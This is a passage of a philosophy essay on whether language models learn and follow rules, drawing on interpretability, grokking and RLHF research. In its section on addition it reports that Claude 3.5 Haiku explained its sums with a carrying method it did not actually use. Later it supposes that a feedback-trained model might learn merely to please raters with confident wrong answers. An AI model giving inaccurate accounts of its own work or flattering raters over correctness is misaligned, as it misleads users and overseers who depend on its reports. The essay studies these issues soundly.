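Barman and colleagues would not accept even a perfect score as proof that a model has a rule, since every test is finite. That is true, but it is equally true of tests on people. Kripke's argument gives no reason to expect that models won't learn rules from finite use, though Barman and colleagues write that it does. His question is just as hard to answer for a person who never gets a sum wrong. Whether a learner goes wrong at 21 digits depends on its biases, memory and training, which have to be studied by experiment.

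### Definitions and orbits

Examiners rarely test people on more than a few cases. This works because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. One or two well-chosen questions will probably expose a student who thinks a haiku is any short poem. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that a model understands, because it may misunderstand in ways no student would.

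In one study, seven models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94 per cent of the time, but they often failed to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. When judging whether something was an example of such a concept, they were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases, whereas guessing would have been wrong in half. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a verse with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not rhyme.

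Newer models may do better on these 32 concepts, but the results still matter to anyone who follows Quine in requiring that a person guided by a rule be able to state it. These models could state the rule but did not apply it reliably.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a rule that a model might have learned without being told it. They trained a network to predict the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it became extremely accurate. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. They trained the network a little further, this time to predict forces, and examined how it generalized. A network that had organized its predictions around Newton's law should have needed only a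 few examples to get the remaining forces right.

The model's predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. The formula that best described them made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different formula. Large language models that were shown some of the forces also failed to use Newton's law to predict the rest, though they could surely have stated the law.

This is a clever test because it examines the network's inductive bias instead of just testing it on more planets. The result is good evidence that the network lacked Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had no general rule at all. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately several decades before Newton published his law, and someone who knew only Kepler's laws would also do badly when asked about forces. The network's training had never required it to predict forces, and it may have had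 rules about orbits, or a patchwork of rules for different kinds of orbit.

### One cause behind many answers

Right answers alone don't show how a model produced them. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed that a system has *tacit knowledge* of a rule only if a single component helps to cause all the transitions from input to output that the rule covers. Suppose a network answers "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in", to "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" and to a dozen similar prompts. It might have a separate route from each prompt to the answer, or all the prompts might activate one internal state, which then leads to "Paris". Only the second arrangement meets Davies's condition. Tacit knowledge in this sense requires more than conforming to the rule, but the rule doesn't have to be written down anywhere in the system.

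Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this condition to language models and notes that it offers a reply to Quine's worry about equivalent grammars. A researcher with access to a system's internals can tell the two networks apart by changing one component. All the answers about the Eiffel Tower will change together if the component is their common cause, but only one will change if each prompt has its own route.

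Davies himself doubted that neural networks could meet the condition. For one component to handle every prompt about coffee, the prompts must have something in common that the component can respond to. In many networks, the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee", and the two patterns need not share any part. Budding replies that they don't have to. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and she argues that this similarity is enough for the same component to handle them.

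Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited facts in the language model GPT-J. They first disrupted the model's inner activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed connections in one of these layers so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new location when they rephrased the question, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same.

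Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to rephrased questions, and some spread too far. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits worked about as well in layers where the first step had not located the fact. This is a serious difficulty, because a successful edit shows that the prompts pass through a common point where something can redirect them, but not that the original answer came from that point. If a city puts up a sign on a bridge and all the traffic turns left, the traffic must all have been crossing the bridge, but it need not have been following a sign there before.

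The location of the Eiffel Tower is also a single fact, and the "rule" for it covers only different ways of asking about that fact. Addition is a harder test of Davies's condition because its rule covers an unlimited number of questions with different answers.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced such a calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, the model answers 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

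When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. It probably learned this explanation from text in which people explain their sums, and learned to add by predicting the answers. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method it used. Qwen3-32B may have shown faulty working but reached correct sums for a similar reason.

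The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has tacit knowledge of addition is mixed. One component plays a part in every sum whose numbers end in 6 and 9. It also became active outside arithmetic, for example when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared. So it is a good candidate for a common cause of a large family of answers. But numbers ending in 4 and 3 need a different component, and no single component seems to underlie all sums.

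That is less damaging than it sounds. Children also memorize 6 + 9 and 4 + 3 separately. What unites their sums is a procedure that uses these facts in one column after another. The model's two-digit sums have something to unite them too, since the model always combines a rough size with a last digit. But this method would not take it far. To find a 20-digit sum from its last digit, the model would have to estimate the rest correctly to the nearest ten, and then the estimate would hardly be rough. Knowing the mechanism therefore gives a reason to expect trouble with long numbers, which a perfect score on two-digit sums would not give. (The reason applies only to sums done in one go. A model that writes out each column can break a long sum into short ones.)

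Lindsey and colleagues did this tracing on a simplified stand-in for the model, and they say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other work still supports the general picture. Barman and colleagues cite a finding by Nikankin and colleagues (2025) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial tricks rather than one general algorithm.

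Barman and colleagues also tested whether they could read the last digit of a sum from the internal state of one of their models, Llama-3.2-1B. After the model's ordinary training on addition, they could do so only 12.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. Extra training in representing numbers raised this to 84.8 per cent. The model still failed on sums longer than those in its training, so having the right information was not enough for it to go on correctly.

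### Two ways round the clock

Some kinds of addition have few enough cases to test them all. In clock arithmetic, numbers wrap round, so 8 + 10 makes 6 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a 113-hour clock, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They used 30 per cent of the sums for training. The network soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

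The network's score on the training sums was perfect both before and after this change, but the cause of its correct answers was different. At first it had memorized them one by one, and by the end it represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles. This is very close to the contrast Davies had in mind.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks learn a different method. To add 2 and 4 on a clock face, for example, such a network finds the point halfway between them, which lies towards 3. The halfway point for 1 and 5 also lies towards 3. For 8 and 10, which also make 6 on a clock, it lies towards 9, on the opposite side. So every pair that makes 6 has its halfway point on the line from 3 to 9, and the network only has to learn which answer goes with which line. The method fails when the two numbers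 are opposite each other, because their halfway point is the centre, which is on every line. The networks handle these pairs by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

These networks are a clear example of what Turner suspected about people, since they perform alike but work differently inside. They are unusual because a researcher can check every possible sum. A thirty-first pot could reveal that two newcomers were sorting by different features, but there is no further sum for which the two kinds of network could give different answers.

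On Davies's condition, both kinds can have tacit knowledge of the same rule, because it requires a common cause behind the answers but doesn't specify which. That seems right. One person may add 59 to 36 by carrying, and another by adding 60 and taking away 1, and both can add. So learners can share a rule without using the same internal process.

The condition does not explain what makes an answer wrong, however. The past-tense network that produced "typted" and "stepted" may well have made both errors from a single cause. If so, it had tacit knowledge of some rule, but not of the one that English speakers hold one another to. Some philosophers conclude that a model could follow a rule only if it belonged to a community whose members hold one another to rules.

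### Who holds a model to a rule

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that language models have no such place. He relies on Brandom's picture of conversation, in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments. Suppose an accountant asks a model to add up some invoices and sends the total to a client. If the total is wrong, the client will complain to her, and she will have to withdraw or defend it. People can call the model's output wrong, but on Fenoglio's view the model never committed itself to anything, so the error does not count as its mistake. Only people judge whether the output is correct and answer for it, and it has no standing in the conversation until someone takes it up.

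Fenoglio holds that a more capable model would be in the same position. His criterion is whether a speaker takes part in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it, and he says no behavioural test could show this. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a place in such a practice. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom other people keep correcting, with a model in a test, which is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements.

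This is a plausible account of who is responsible for the invoices, but a much less convincing one of who can add. If everyone in an office stopped relying on a bookkeeper's figures and correcting them, she would lose her standing but would not forget how to add. Because Fenoglio makes standing independent of ability, he cannot use a lack of standing to show that an ability is missing.

One reply is that people do correct models, much as Sellars's adults correct a child. Developers train most chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes negative feedback of this kind as a form of normative "sanctioning" and holds that it provides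 a standard of correctness for what the chatbot says.

But a parrot's owner corrects it too, and that did not make it a speaker. The feedback also enforces a slightly different standard from the one the reply depends on. Raters choose the answer they prefer, which may be a confident wrong answer rather than a hesitant right one. A model that learned only to please them would be like the schoolboy who says "10" because the other pupils are saying it.

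The girl differed from the parrot partly because she could correct others and withdraw a correction for a good reason. Models can now do something similar. Most chatbots would point out that "2, 4, 6, 9" leaves out the 8, and would withdraw the objection on learning that these were house numbers. Leibo and colleagues observe that AI systems already sanction their users, and discuss an artificial teacher that would discipline disruptive children. Fenoglio could answer that such corrections count only because people set up the systems and accept the results. That may be true, but a child's corrections also count only if other people accept them.

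His claim that people alone enforce correctness is also hard to apply to proofs in Lean, where a computer rejects a faulty step before any person has read it. People chose the rules that Lean enforces, but a player can break the rules of chess, which people also chose, without anyone noticing.

Could agents have a practice without any people in it? *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that were rewarded for success in a shared task and came to use particular signals for their own states, though nobody had given them a rule for this. According to the paper, whether they follow a rule or merely act in accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments, since the structural facts are the same either way. That conclusion is premature, because further facts would bear on the question, such as whether an agent that receives the wrong signal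 treats it as an error or simply adapts to it.

Some philosophers give human feedback an even larger role. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, attributes to Patrick Butlin, and to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, the view that a chatbot's words can refer to things in the world because people have corrected it in conversation, while the words of a model trained only on text cannot. He objects that if a model were already so good at dialogue that the feedback changed nothing in it, the model before feedback and the chatbot after it would be identical, connection for connection, but on this view only the chatbot would understand language. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people copied both and put the copies online, some of the copies would understand and others wouldn't, although nobody could tell them apart by examining them.

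Two otherwise identical things can differ in some properties. One identical twin can be married and the other not, and Sellars's early and late bees could differ only in their history. A model's history could similarly help determine which community's standard applies to its words. But the two models would answer every question the same way, through the same internal processes. If "grasp" means whatever enables a learner to go on correctly, they have the same grasp, and the feedback makes no difference to it.

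Søgaard also describes the opposite case, in which two models have the same history but differ inside. Both learn from the same text, starting from different random settings, and both correctly complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has connected "door" with "slams", and the other has connected it with "Benny". Neither made a mistake, so anyone correcting them would have treated them alike. To find out which one had learned something about slamming, a researcher could trace the cause of the answer, or give both models "Benny waters the" and see which one still answers "door".
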